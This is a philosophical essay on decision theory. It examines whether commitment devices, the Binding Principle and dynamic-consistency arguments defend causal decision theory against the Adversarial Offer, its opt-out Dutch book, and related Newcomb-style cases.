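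A commitment made after the prediction can be worth having in cases other than the buyer's. Meacham describes a man in the desert halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Death has already written down the city where he will meet the man, based on a highly reliable prediction. Each time the man starts towards one city, he comes to think that Death is waiting there and turns back. He knows he will waste four hours this way before nightfall forces him to go to the nearer city. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and walk straight there. Death would probably still be waiting, but the man would avoid the wasted four hours. Like the buyer's commitment to decline, his commitment is useful because it changes what he later does.

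### Commitments that the predictor cannot see

A commitment can influence a prediction only if the predictor can detect it or its effects. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) discusses a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if he expects her to pay him once they reach town. If she is a causal decision theorist, she knows that she will have no reason to pay by then. She would therefore visibly commit to paying if she could, and would accept a penalty to have fewer options later. A secret commitment would be useless, because the driver would still leave her in the desert.

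In Newcomb's problem, a secret commitment made before the prediction is no better than a commitment made after it. Suppose the predictor cannot detect that the agent has bound herself to one-boxing, and still expects her to take both boxes. If he is 75% accurate, he puts the million in the opaque box only a quarter of the time. She can then expect $250,000 from taking one box and $251,000 from taking both, so either commitment costs her $1,000.

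In the Adversarial Offer, a secret commitment to decline is worth as much as a public one. If the buyer locks her money in a safe without telling anybody, the seller will probably still expect her to buy a box and will leave that box empty, but this does not affect her because she will not buy it. She still saves 25 cents on average.

If she can commit in secret, however, declining may no longer be her best option. Suppose she knows that she would otherwise buy box 1, and that the seller has a 75% chance of predicting this. If she secretly binds herself to buy box 2 and he does not allow for it, box 2 is full with probability at least 0.75, so she gains at least $1.25 on average after paying for it. She gains because she has become harder to predict. For the same reason, if she had a device that bound her to follow the toss of a coin he could not predict, committing to it would be better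 than committing to decline, since it would earn her 50 cents on average.

Whether she can do this depends on what the seller's stated accuracy covers. Neal requires that in a proper Newcomb problem, nothing the participant knows, including private knowledge about herself, should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy given her choice. A secret contract that fooled the predictor would violate this condition. If we apply the same condition to the Adversarial Offer, the seller is also right three times in four about secretly bound buyers, so binding herself to box 2 has an expected value of −$0.25 and the buyer should decline. If the condition fails, she can exploit the seller and doesn't need a defence against him.

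### Commitments that might fail

Real devices sometimes fail. The friend who is looking after her money might give it back too early, or the contract might turn out to be unenforceable. Suppose that the device has a probability r of holding her to declining, and that she buys a box if it fails. If the seller is as accurate in those cases as in any others, the device saves her the average loss only when it works. The most she will pay is then

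r × q(3a − 2).

A commitment device that works 90% of the time is worth 22.5 cents to her if she is certain to receive the offer and the seller predicts correctly 75% of the time. In Newcomb's problem with the same predictive accuracy, an equally reliable device would be worth 90% of $499,000, or $449,100, before the prediction.

But a seller who sees the contract might assume that it will hold, predict no purchase and fill both boxes. If the device then fails, she buys a full box and gains $2. A 10% chance of failure is then worth 20 cents on average, so she would pay up to 45 cents for the device, more than for one that never failed. She profits from the defect only because the seller has overlooked it. If he allows for it, and predicts her choices after a failure as well as he predicts anyone's, the most she would pay falls back to 22.5 cents.

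More seriously, she will want the device to fail. On Tuesday, buying looks at least 50 cents better to her than declining, and $1.625 better if she had been confident of declining and thinks the seller's errors are evenly split between the two boxes. She would therefore pay up to that amount to be released from her contract. The friend who is entitled to her $5 forfeit would gain by agreeing, because he gets nothing if she honours the contract. If he offers to release her for 40 cents, she will accept and buy a box.

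A seller who can foresee this will treat her as an ordinary buyer, and she will lose 25 cents on average, on top of the 40 cents for her release and whatever the contract cost her. So on Saturday she should pay for the contract only if she expects her friend to refuse any offer she makes him on Tuesday. If he wants to make money, he may need to commit in advance to refusing.

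## Does paying to be held to declining avoid the loss?

A buyer who pays twenty-five cents for a commitment device that works is still that much poorer, while someone who simply declines the boxes gets the same protection from the seller for free. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this difference to turn the buyer's average loss into a certain one.

### The opt-out

In their second case, Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out, the seller makes his prediction and fills the boxes by the usual rule on Sunday. On Monday he tells the buyer that he will not offer her the boxes if she pays him $0.20. If she doesn't pay, he offers them on Tuesday. She knows all of this on Monday. The seller has not tried to predict whether she will pay to opt out, and she cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

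A causal decision theorist works backwards from Tuesday. If she sees the boxes, she will buy one. On Monday she expects, as an onlooker would, that this purchase will lose her 25 cents on average. The fee is only 20 cents, so she pays it.

She has now lost 20 cents whatever the seller predicted. She knew that she could have refused to pay on Monday and declined the boxes on Tuesday at no cost. The certainty of this loss matters because the original offer loses her 25 cents only on average, and a causal theorist can say that buying a box had a positive expected value by the right measure, but she cannot say this about a certain payment of 20 cents.

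Oesterheld and Conitzer call the case a Dutch book, a set of deals that the agent finds acceptable when each is offered but that together guarantee a loss. It is an unusual one, because the buyer accepts only one deal and does so to avoid the other. One might also object that the seller knows his own prediction, whereas a bookmaker in a genuine Dutch book must not know more than his customer. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a separate predictor could fill the boxes and give them to the seller closed, so that he knows no more about their contents than the buyer does.

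### The opt-out as a commitment device

Suppose that, instead of paying the seller, the buyer pays a friend 20 cents to hold all her money until Wednesday. She will not buy a box on Tuesday, and she will be 20 cents poorer. Paying the seller has the same result, except that the seller receives the fee. In both cases the contents of the boxes make no difference to her, and she would pay at most the 25 cents she otherwise expects to lose.

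The opt-out already lets the buyer ensure, for a fee, that she doesn't buy. Oesterheld and Conitzer's stipulation that she cannot commit herself on Monday therefore excludes only free or cheaper ways of doing so, though a causal theorist may suspect that it creates the problem. Moving the opt-out to Saturday, before the prediction, wouldn't help, since she would pay the same fee then.

The commitment defence and the critics' charge therefore both rest on the buyer's willingness to pay in advance to make sure that she declines. Defenders of CDT take this to show that the theory can protect her, while critics take it as an example of how others can exploit her.

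The defence succeeds if commitment is free. The buyer then binds herself to declining and keeps all her money, provided that nobody also offers to bind her to buying a box after the prediction. A seller might provide a free commitment by accident. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider a simpler scheme in which he sells her a box and then lets her reverse the purchase for a small fee. Once she has paid $1, she thinks her box is worth 75 cents, so she would return it for a refund of 90 cents. But if she knows about the refund beforehand, she expects that she would return any box she bought and lose 10 cents, so she declines. This is why Oesterheld and Conitzer put the extra choice before the offer rather than after it.

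A buyer who pays to commit to declining loses that payment instead of losing money on a box. The table below compares her results for one offer and for ten, assuming the seller predicts correctly three times in four and she cares only about the total.

| | One offer | Ten offers |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a box each time | −$0.25 on average | −$2.50 on average |
| Pays the $0.20 opt-out each time | −$0.20 for certain | −$2.00 for certain |
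| Pays $0.10 once for a device that lasts | −$0.10 for certain | −$0.10 for certain |
| Has a free device | $0 | $0 |
| Declines without a device | $0 | $0 |

How much she loses depends on the market for commitments. If several friends would look after her money, competition might bring the price close to zero. If the seller is the only person who can protect her, he can charge almost 25 cents each time, or almost $2.50 for permanent protection from ten offers.

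The seller might then announce offers only to sell protection from them. In the original case he would rather the buyer refused the opt-out, since he makes 25 cents on average when she buys a box and only 20 cents when she pays the fee. But the fee is certain, and he can collect it again by announcing another offer next week. Refusing to pay can sometimes discourage extortion, but it wouldn't discourage this seller, because he makes more on average if the buyer refuses and then buys a box.

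Declining the boxes would discourage the seller, which could give the buyer a causal reason to decline if he plans to return often enough. Suppose she would otherwise buy a box every week, and the seller would give up for good if she declined once. If she is confident of declining this week, buying looks $1.625 better to her than declining, but preventing seven later offers is worth $1.75, so CDT would recommend declining. This doesn't help with a single offer, and Neal excludes such motives from Newcomb's problem by requiring that participants have no reason to influence later predictions.

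### Insurance against a foreseen purchase

A causal theorist can defend the opt-out fee as insurance. A homeowner who insures her house is certain to lose the premium, but she isn't irrational to pay it. The buyer gives up 20 cents to avoid an average loss of 25 cents. Oesterheld and Conitzer also describe a version in which the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account, decides on Monday whether to pay the fee. If she knows he will buy a box, it seems sensible for her to pay. A buyer who can foresee her own purchase is in much the same position on Monday.

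This is a good defence of the payment, but it doesn't explain why the buyer should need insurance. Unlike a homeowner, who can't prevent a fire by deciding that there won't be one, the buyer could avoid the loss by declining. If buying a box would be a mistake, CDT recommends the mistake. If it wouldn't be, she is paying to stop herself from choosing rationally. An orthodox causal theorist has to accept the second description. She can consistently say that it is rational on Monday to prevent a purchase that would be rational on Tuesday, but she can no longer describe the fee as protection against a lapse.

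Schwarz avoids this difficulty by denying that buying a box is rational. He thinks it is all right for an agent to pay the 20 cents if she knows that she is inclined to buy a box, but he considers that inclination stupid. Under the version of CDT he prefers, she cannot rationally settle on either box, so he holds that CDT, properly understood, does not permit the choices that add up to a sure loss.

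If the seller cannot foresee how the causal decision theorist's indecision will end, she should not pay to opt out. She will then do better on average than an evidential decision theorist, who declines and gets nothing. If the seller can foresee it, and Schwarz is right that buying nothing is then better, she again has no reason to pay. But if rationality neither permits nor forbids any option in that case, she should pay if she expects, for whatever reason, to buy a box. Schwarz is unsure how bad that result would be.

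If Schwarz is right that the buyer shouldn't buy a box, she doesn't need the commitment defence. But his preference for declining comes from intuition about the case, since declining is as unstable as buying on his version of CDT. A buyer who relied on that theory alone couldn't be sure she would decline, so she might still think it prudent to pay for the commitment.

Schwarz is more troubled by a case from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, in which the agent pays after her first choice. She takes one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in a cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box he expects her to end up with, $100 in the box after it and a debt of $100 in the box before it. If she is about to keep her box, she thinks it is empty and the next one contains $100. If she is about to swap, she thinks her current box contains the debt and the next one is empty.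 Swapping looks $100 better either way, so CDT tells her to pay, and she probably ends up with an empty box, having lost $60. An evidential decision theorist would keep her first box and break even.

The causal agent cannot call this payment insurance against a foolish first choice, because the three boxes were equally good choices. Schwarz replies that the set-up favours evidential decision theorists, as Newcomb's problem does. The predictor leaves evidential decision theorists with an empty box that they can swap for a full one, but leaves causal decision theorists with a debt and an empty box. A similar reply would not explain the loss in the Opt-Out case, because any buyer could have kept her money by refusing both offers, however the seller had filled the boxes.

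### Spencer's two rooms

Spencer (2021), in *An argument against causal decision theory*, makes a similar objection with a case in which nobody sells the agent anything. An agent can take an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already distributed $100 between the boxes. If he predicted that she would take one box, he put all the money in the other. If he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each box.

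By the same reasoning as in the Adversarial Offer, at least one box looks worth $50 or more whatever she believes about the prediction, so CDT recommends taking it instead of the envelope. Like declining in the Adversarial Offer, the envelope is a safe option that always looks worse than one of the boxes.

Spencer then adds an earlier choice between two rooms. In Room 1 the agent receives $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. An agent who knows that she always follows CDT also knows that, in Room 2, she would take a box that the Frustrater had probably left empty. If his predictions are almost perfect, Room 2 is worth almost nothing to her. Spencer also works out a case with a less reliable predictor. The agent thinks each box has a 40% chance of containing the whole $100, and that she would then have only a 20% chance of picking the right one. She gives the remaining 20% to an even split.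 Room 2 is then worth

0.4 × $20 + 0.4 × $20 + 0.2 × $50 = $26,

so she chooses Room 1. She leaves with $35, although she could have had $40 by entering Room 2 and taking the envelope.

Spencer argues that this choice violates what he calls the Guaranteed Principle. A decision guarantees an amount if the agent knows of a particular option that would yield it, and forces an amount if she knows that every option would yield it. Under the principle, a rational agent always strictly prefers a decision that guarantees an amount to one that forces a smaller amount. Room 2 guarantees $40 and Room 1 forces $35, so she should prefer Room 2. Spencer justifies the principle by arguing that a rational agent is never worse off for having more options, since she expects to choose well among them.

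The principle also applies to the Opt-Out case, where Tuesday's offer guarantees $0 and paying the fee guarantees a loss of 20 cents. But it does not forbid every payment to commit. Committing early to one-box in Newcomb's problem also influences the prediction, whereas the opt-out fee only stops her from choosing an option she would otherwise prefer.

Spencer accepts that some agents should prefer to have fewer options. His example is someone with a brain lesion that makes him choose badly in certain decisions, and who would be right to avoid them. He thinks a causal decision theorist is likewise right to choose Room 1, because $35 is better than a box that is almost certainly empty. He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2. He also thinks a perfectly rational agent never needs protection from her own dispositions to choose. A defender of commitment must instead hold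 that a perfectly rational agent can have good reason to pay to restrict her own choices, even when the restriction affects nothing except what she chooses.

A commitment device could leave the agent worse off in Two Rooms. If she could choose a room and a box together, CDT would recommend entering Room 2 and taking the better-looking box. Spencer notes that this would remove the conflict between CDT and the Guaranteed Principle, but he denies that agents have such combined options. Even if they did, a reliable Frustrater would probably have left that box empty. The agent would satisfy the principle but usually get nothing, whereas she would have had $35 without the device. A version of CDT that evaluates present and future acts the same way also satisfies the principle here, but not in every case.

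### Ahmed's sequential bets

Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, explains how a causal decision theorist can face a guaranteed loss over a sequence of choices. When she evaluates an option, she ignores what choosing it would indicate about things it cannot affect, but once she has chosen, she considers that evidence in her later decisions. Ahmed blames the idea that agents have a special perspective on the acts they are considering, which makes evidential connections that observers can see irrelevant or invisible to them.

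His Newcomb Insurance problem shows the change. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. Before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right about her choice. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The totals are as follows.

| | Predicted one box | Predicted two boxes |
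|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor is right more than three times in four, CDT and EDT both tell the agent to bet that he was right. But whatever he predicted, agents who bet on him would have made $50 more by switching their choice of boxes and betting against him. Causal theorists defend two-boxing on the grounds that one-boxers could have done better, and Ahmed argues that they cannot use this principle for single choices while violating it over a sequence.

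Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, replies that an agent controls only what she does now and should treat her future acts like another person's. In a prisoner's dilemma, two people who each do the best they can may end up worse off than if both had cooperated, but we don't conclude that either chose badly. Similarly, a better sequence of acts is irrelevant to an agent who cannot choose the whole sequence at once.

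Spencer, who rejects CDT on other grounds, agrees that exploitation over a sequence of choices doesn't refute it. In his version of Ahmed's case, the transparent box contains $10, and the opaque box contains $50 if the predictor expected one-boxing and a debt of $50 if he expected two-boxing. The bets are the same as in Ahmed's case. A causal decision theorist who thinks both predictions equally likely takes both boxes and then bets that the predictor was right, which loses her $15 for certain. Taking one box and betting that he was wrong would have gained her $25 for certain. Spencer represents the agent at the two stages as two players in a prisoner's dilemma. Both want the largest total, but the second has learned which boxes the first took and so has different beliefs about the prediction. Spencer thinks both players choose rationally.

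He denies that this excuse works in Two Rooms. If the agent thinks A and B are equally likely to contain the $100, she values entering Room 2 and taking either box at $50, and entering and taking the envelope at $40. She would assign the same values once inside. Yet she chooses the $35 in Room 1, even though she values every option in Room 2 more highly at both stages.

The same is true of the Opt-Out case. Suppose the buyer is certain that the seller predicted a purchase and thinks he was equally likely to have predicted either box. On both Monday and Tuesday, she values refusing the opt-out and buying a particular box at $0.50, refusing both offers at $0, and paying the fee at −$0.20. These values use her beliefs about the boxes before she takes her own choice as evidence. Paying the fee ranks last on both days, so she and her later self don't have conflicting interests like players in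 a prisoner's dilemma. She pays only because she values a purchase she predicts less than one she is choosing.

A causal theorist might reply that her opponents face similar problems. According to *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024), the assumptions behind recent charges of inconsistency over time would make any decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates count as inconsistent. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, which presents another way of extracting a sure loss, also accepts that both CDT and EDT are inconsistent over time. It claims that only CDT is vulnerable to its Dutch book, but does not settle how much weight such arguments deserve. In the Opt-Out case, at least, an evidential decision theorist who expects to keep following her theory refuses to pay on Monday, declines the boxes on Tuesday and keeps her 20 cents.

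## Does the inability to commit excuse the theory?

A causal theorist can admit that the buyer loses money and still deny that CDT is at fault. On this view, the buyer loses because she had no way to bind herself, and a theory of rational choice is not responsible for what its followers are able to do. The idea goes back to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, a draft of the article they published in 2004. They were writing about agents who face infinitely many choices, not about predictors. They held that in some situations rational people are punished "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind".

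Meacham turned this into the Binding Principle, under which a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. The three philosophers had not stated the principle in these terms, but they confirmed to Meacham that he had understood their position. Elga also pointed out that it needs a restriction. A rule of maximising expected utility if you can bind yourself and minimising it if you cannot goes wrong only for people who cannot bind themselves, yet nobody would excuse it for that reason. Meacham suggests applying the principle only to rules, such as CDT, whose advice depends solely on the agent's credences, utilities and available acts.

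### Satan's Apple

Satan's Apple is the case that best supports the principle. In Meacham's version, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so that he has offered her every piece within two minutes. The first piece is worth 1/2 unit to her, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden, which is worth 10 units to her. She believes that her decision about one piece neither influences her decisions about the others nor gives her evidence about them.

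When Satan offers the first piece, Eve considers what she might do later. If she is going to accept infinitely many other pieces, she will lose Eden anyway, and the first piece at least gains her 1/2. If she is going to accept only finitely many others, one more will not cost her Eden, and she again gains 1/2. So she should take it. The same argument applies to every other piece, and she takes them all. Her total is

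(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) − 10 = 1 − 10 = −9.

Refusing every piece would have given Eve 0. Because of what she believes about her other decisions, EDT recommends the same choices as CDT, so she ends up outside Eden whichever theory she follows.

Eve cannot save herself with a plan that she remains free to abandon, because even if she plans to stop after a million pieces, she will still have a good reason to take the next one. But suppose she can bind herself, when Satan offers the first piece, to take the first n pieces and no more. She then gets 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is about 0.999 for ten pieces. No number is best, since another piece always adds something. Meacham therefore lets decision theory permit any act that comes close enough to the upper limit. Eve may then bind herself to some large finite number of pieces, and she keeps both Eden and nearly all of the apple.

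Eve's device would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Arntzenius and colleagues credit Jamie Dreier with noticing that it would fail if there were even a tiny independent chance of a lapse at each later piece. If that chance were one in ten million, she would still accept infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with an infinite series of advisers to make it more plausible that she reasons correctly. Each adviser sits in a separate cubicle, cares only about Eve's interests and decides about one piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so he should recommend taking piece 37, and every other adviser should reason likewise. Eve is ruined although no adviser has made a mistake. Arntzenius and colleagues also deny that a series of individually rational choices could be irrational as a whole, because people only ever face particular decisions at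 particular times.

The story of the advisers does not transfer easily to the Adversarial Offer. Eve's disaster comes from a combination of choices, each of which improves her position given the others, and binding gives her control over the combination. The buyer makes a single choice, which alone loses her money on average. Eve's case also depends on there being infinitely many pieces, while the seller needs only two boxes. If Satan had only a million pieces and the penalty applied only to taking all of them, Eve would take every piece but the last.

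### Applying the principle to the buyer

Used as a defence of CDT, the principle yields a short argument.

1. Only agents who cannot bind themselves lose money to the seller.
2. A loss that befalls only agents who cannot bind themselves does not count against a decision theory.
3. So the buyer's loss does not count against CDT.

The first premise is false, because some agents who can bind themselves lose money too. In the basic Adversarial Offer, the seller has already put the money in the boxes when the buyer's decision begins. Even if the buyer could bind herself in any way from then on, she would bind herself to buying a box that the seller had probably left empty. The premise looks true if she hears about the offer on Saturday and can then bind herself for free, because she commits to declining and loses nothing.

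Meacham makes a similar point about Newcomb's problem. If the predictor made his prediction before the agent was born, she cannot influence it by committing, so even a causal decision theorist who can bind herself will take both boxes and leave with $1,000.

A defender could narrow the first premise to agents who cannot bind themselves *in time*, and change the second premise to match. But the amended principle would excuse almost anything. Suppose the seller had predicted each buyer's choice before the buyer was born. No buyer could then bind herself in time, so the principle would excuse every loss to the seller, whatever theory led to it. It would excuse a rule that told people to buy box 1 regardless of their beliefs. Yet any of these buyers could keep her money by refusing to buy.

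The result also depends on which commitments are available. If the only commitment a buyer can make on Monday is a free one to decline, she keeps her money, but if she can also commit to buying, she loses money on average. This is a problem for a principle that attributes her loss to her limited ability to bind herself, because here she loses when she has more ways to do so.

The Binding Principle does better with the opt-out, because only a buyer who cannot bind herself on Monday pays the fee. If true, it would therefore answer the Dutch book, but it would not excuse the average loss of 25 cents on the original offer. This success is limited because Oesterheld and Conitzer put more weight on the original offer than on the version with the opt-out.

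### What else the principle would excuse

Causal theorists also have reason to be wary of the principle because it affects other arguments. One is the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, according to which EDT must be doing something right in Newcomb's problem if its followers end up richer. Causal theorists have replied with cases in which EDT's followers do badly. If both theories sometimes leave their followers poorer, the argument does not favour EDT.

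Meacham discusses two such cases. The first, from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes, whatever the agent sees, so their followers tend to get $1,000. Someone who would take only the first box, even if she saw that it was empty, would tend to get $1,000,000.

The second case, from Arntzenius, concerns bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, so it is worth

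0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70.

A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, and has an expected value of −$0.70. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win. A causal decision theorist ignores the prediction and backs the Yankees every time, gaining an average of $7 over the series. An evidential decision theorist reasons that if she is going to win, she would rather win $2 than $1, and if she is going to lose, she would rather lose $1 than $2. She therefore backs the Red Sox whatever the prediction, and loses an average of $7 over the series.

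The Binding Principle removes both cases from the debate. An evidential decision theorist who could bind herself would commit to taking one box before seeing the contents, and to betting on the Yankees before hearing the predictor, so she loses money only if she cannot bind herself. The causal decision theorist does not have this excuse in Newcomb's problem, because if the prediction was made before she was born, she ends up with $1,000 even if she can bind herself. A causal theorist who adopts the principle to explain away the buyer's losses therefore gives up two of the best replies to an older objection.

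A similar case might be made against an evidential decision theorist who can bind herself. Meacham considers a version of the transparent problem in which the agent's earliest beliefs already tell her what the boxes contain. She would take both boxes and end up poor. But he argues that this case lacks the force of the original argument because she never expects taking one box to make her rich. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can foresee that one act would probably leave her richer, and she still chooses the other.

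The principle would also help both theories with a different worry. Brian Skyrms observed that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so one can ask whether a theory recommends its own adoption. Meacham restricts the question to agents who will revise their beliefs properly, keep the same utilities and follow the theory they adopt. Even for them, CDT does not always recommend itself. In Satan's Apple, it ranks its own advice below a rule that has Eve take only the first 100 pieces. EDT fails in the same way when Newcomb's boxes are transparent. But if Eve can bind herself, she can follow CDT and still get what the 100-piece rule would have given her. On the Binding Principle, then, failing to recommend itself in these cases would not count against either theory.

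The third application is to unstable decisions, in which settling on any option makes another look better. Meacham's traveller between Damascus and Aleppo wastes his four hours only if he cannot bind himself to one city, so the principle implies that the wasted hours are no objection to CDT.

### The comparison with randomising

Meacham argues against the Binding Principle by comparing it with an earlier defence of CDT. Some causal theorists hoped to deal with unstable decisions by appealing to "mixed acts", in which an agent makes her action depend on a chance event such as a coin toss. The instability often disappears if she can do this.

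Meacham finds it implausible that real people always have mixed acts available, since they often have no suitable chance device to hand and it is hard to see how they could randomise without one. If decision theory were instead restricted to agents who can randomise, it would give the rest of us no guidance. The remaining option is what he calls the Mixed Acts Principle: counterintuitive results do not count against a theory if they arise only for agents without mixed acts.

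He objects that this changes the decision problem. A traveller who must go to Damascus or Aleppo has two options, and allowing him to randomise gives him infinitely many. If Death cannot predict the coin, tossing it also raises the traveller's chance of survival from almost zero to 50%. A theory's success in this easier problem does not show whether it gives good advice in the original one.

Mixed acts are worth having, but so is omniscience, and nobody would excuse a theory's bad advice on the grounds that an omniscient agent would not have suffered from it. In the Adversarial Offer, an omniscient buyer would know which box was full and would always make $2, but that does not defend CDT's advice to a buyer who has to guess.

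Meacham thinks the Mixed Acts Principle may get its appeal from a more modest claim, based on the idea that "ought" implies "can". This claim is that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without mixed acts, it would be unfair to count that result against any particular rule. He accepts this claim but denies that it helps CDT, because EDT avoids instability without mixed acts.

He then makes the same case against the Binding Principle. Adding binding acts gives the agent a different problem, so the fact that Eve would have done well if she could have bound herself does not excuse her failure in the original problem. The modest claim again fails to help, because a rule that told Eve to do what she would have wanted to bind herself to do would let her stay in Eden even if she could not bind herself.

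A supporter of the principle might answer that the comparison is meant as a diagnosis. If Eve keeps Eden when she can bind herself, and everything else stays the same, this suggests that her inability to bind herself ruined her. But changing her decision rule also saves her, so the comparison does not show that the rule played no part in her ruin. In Eve's case, the supporter can at least say that both standard theories fail and that only a less familiar kind of rule succeeds. But in the buyer's case, EDT already recommends declining, without any need for binding or a coin.

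Meacham allows that CDT or EDT might still be the best theory, all things considered. He claims that disasters such as Eve's are drawbacks, which one should weigh against a theory's advantages.

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* also examines attempts to solve Eve's problem by binding. It emphasises that agents like her are open to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look acceptable but together drain their money, although their preferences have no obvious defect. This suggests another defence of the buyer, that being open to exploitation doesn't show that an agent is irrational. Arntzenius and colleagues take that view of Dutch books only in infinite cases, so it doesn't cover the seller's Dutch book, which has two decisions.

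### Capacities an ideal agent might need

Schwarz accepts Meacham's comparison but is "somewhat sympathetic" to the view that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves. Meacham regards the corresponding claim about randomising as clearly false. Schwarz had already endorsed that claim in 2015, so he doesn't think the analogy counts against the claim about binding.

Schwarz attributes the claim about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they are more cautious. They say that rational people should welcome the capacity to bind themselves, but that lacking it is not a deficiency in rationality. On their view, the buyer may be perfectly rational and merely unlucky to lack this capacity. If Schwarz's suggestion is right, she falls short of an ideal, and her losses perhaps do not count against a theory of ideal rationality.

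Whether that excuse is fair depends on whether the power to bind oneself is more like a skill or an option. Decision theorists routinely idealise an agent's skills, assuming for instance that she makes no mistakes in arithmetic, and nobody blames CDT for losses that come from bad sums. They do not usually idealise her options. Schwarz's suggestion is reasonable if binding resembles skill at arithmetic, but if it resembles having a third city to flee to, Meacham is right that the defender has swapped one problem for another. The timing of the prediction favours Meacham. Even an ideal agent cannot influence a prediction already made, so if she first hears of the offer on Tuesday, after the prediction, being able to bind herself does not help her.

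Randomising would help her more, because she could still toss a coin on Tuesday and would profit on average if the seller could not predict the result. But Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a seller who leaves both boxes empty if he predicts that she will randomise. If she is about to toss a coin, she expects both boxes to be empty and would rather not buy, but if she is about to decline, she expects both to be full and would rather buy one. A defender could require ideal agents to be able to conceal whether they are randomising, too. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that one might then as well say that problems like Newcomb's cannot arise or do not matter.

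### Advice for people who cannot commit

Oesterheld and Conitzer also object to relying on ideal capacities at all. They argue that it is realistic to assume the buyer cannot commit herself on Monday, because people cannot bind themselves to whatever course of action they like. They add that even if causal theorists declared such cases outside the scope of CDT, we would still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents.

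A causal theorist could object that the buyer does not need a general power to bind herself. She only has to leave her money with a friend, which most people can do. This is a fair reply for a buyer who hears about the offer on Saturday, but it does not help someone who first meets the seller on Tuesday, with her money on her and the boxes already filled. An orthodox causal theorist has to tell her to buy. To defend that advice, he must argue that buying is rational because she cannot change what is in the boxes. He would have to make the same argument if she had been able to bind herself all along but had not known she would need to.

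## Is committing an ordinary causal act, or a sign of inconsistency over time?

On Saturday the buyer pays a friend to keep her from buying a box, and on Tuesday she wishes he would return her money. On both days her only goal is to end up with as much money as possible. Decision theorists call this dynamic inconsistency. An agent is dynamically inconsistent if she prefers in advance a course of action that she will later prefer not to follow, even though her basic goals have not changed.

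Critics of CDT can use this to argue that the commitment defence only shows that people who follow CDT will pay to avoid acting on its advice.

### One rule applied to two acts

Causal theorists reply that the buyer is evaluating different acts on the two days. *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper, 1981), an early statement of the causal approach, begins with the rule that an agent should ask, for each act she considers, what would happen if she performed it.

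Suppose she applies this rule to Newcomb's problem on Saturday, before the predictor has examined her, and could sign a contract binding her to take one box. The rule requires her to sign, because the predictor would probably find out and put the million in the opaque box. By Tuesday she can no longer affect what is in the box, so if she is still free to choose, the rule requires her to take both boxes.

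Signing the contract and taking the box are separate acts with separate effects, and by the same rule she should sign the contract and should not take the box. She would contradict herself only if she gave different answers to the same question.

Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this reply for Newcomb's problem. They distinguish the time before the predictor observes the agent, perhaps with a brain scanner, from the time after, and they cite Eric Barnes (1997), James Joyce (1999) and Meacham for the claim that CDT recommends committing before the observation. They also cite Joyce for a well-known defence of taking both boxes, which is that the two-boxer makes the best of her situation given what is in the opaque box. The two positions are compatible because her situation is not yet fixed before the observation.

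Everyday commitments often have this structure. A builder might offer a penalty clause for late work to win a contract. He wants the clause while the client is deciding, because it makes her more likely to hire him. If the work then runs late, he would rather not pay the penalty. His goals haven't changed, and nobody would accuse him of inconsistency, because the clause has already helped him win the contract.

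The decision theorist Nate Soares has used a harder example, a job interview, to argue that problems like Newcomb's are common. A candidate who knows she will be bold will seem confident, which will impress the interviewer. Soares thinks a causal agent who committed to being bold would have to use something other than causal reasoning during the interview. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, answers that the commitment restricts what she can do in the interview, so she doesn't have to violate CDT once she is there.

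His answer works if the commitment removes the other options. If the candidate has resolved to be bold but could still hold back, she faces the difficulty Meacham raised about resolve, and CDT will evaluate her behaviour in the interview by its effects from then on. Being bold may still pass that test, since acting boldly at the start may, as DiGiovanni suggests, build her confidence and influence the interviewer. Declining a box on Tuesday has no ordinary effects of this kind in its favour.

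In the comments on DiGiovanni's essay, a reader objects that if causal agents keep committing themselves to behave as a rival theory recommends, the rival theory seems to have won. DiGiovanni replies that the two kinds of agent still behave differently when a commitment cannot influence anyone else. A causal agent commits because committing has good effects, which gives her no reason to act as if she had committed when she never had the chance. Her payment on Saturday does not require her to judge her acts by the policies they belong to, though whether she should is a separate question.

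### The same pattern in evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theorists cannot object to every disagreement of this kind, because their own theory produces some. When Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an evidential decision theorist takes both boxes whatever she sees in them, because her choice gives her no further evidence about the contents. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, she should expect only $11,000 on average.

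Before she looks, binding herself to take one box would be strong evidence that the million is there, so she would expect $990,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 to make the commitment. Minutes later, she would want to be paid at least $1,000 to accept it.

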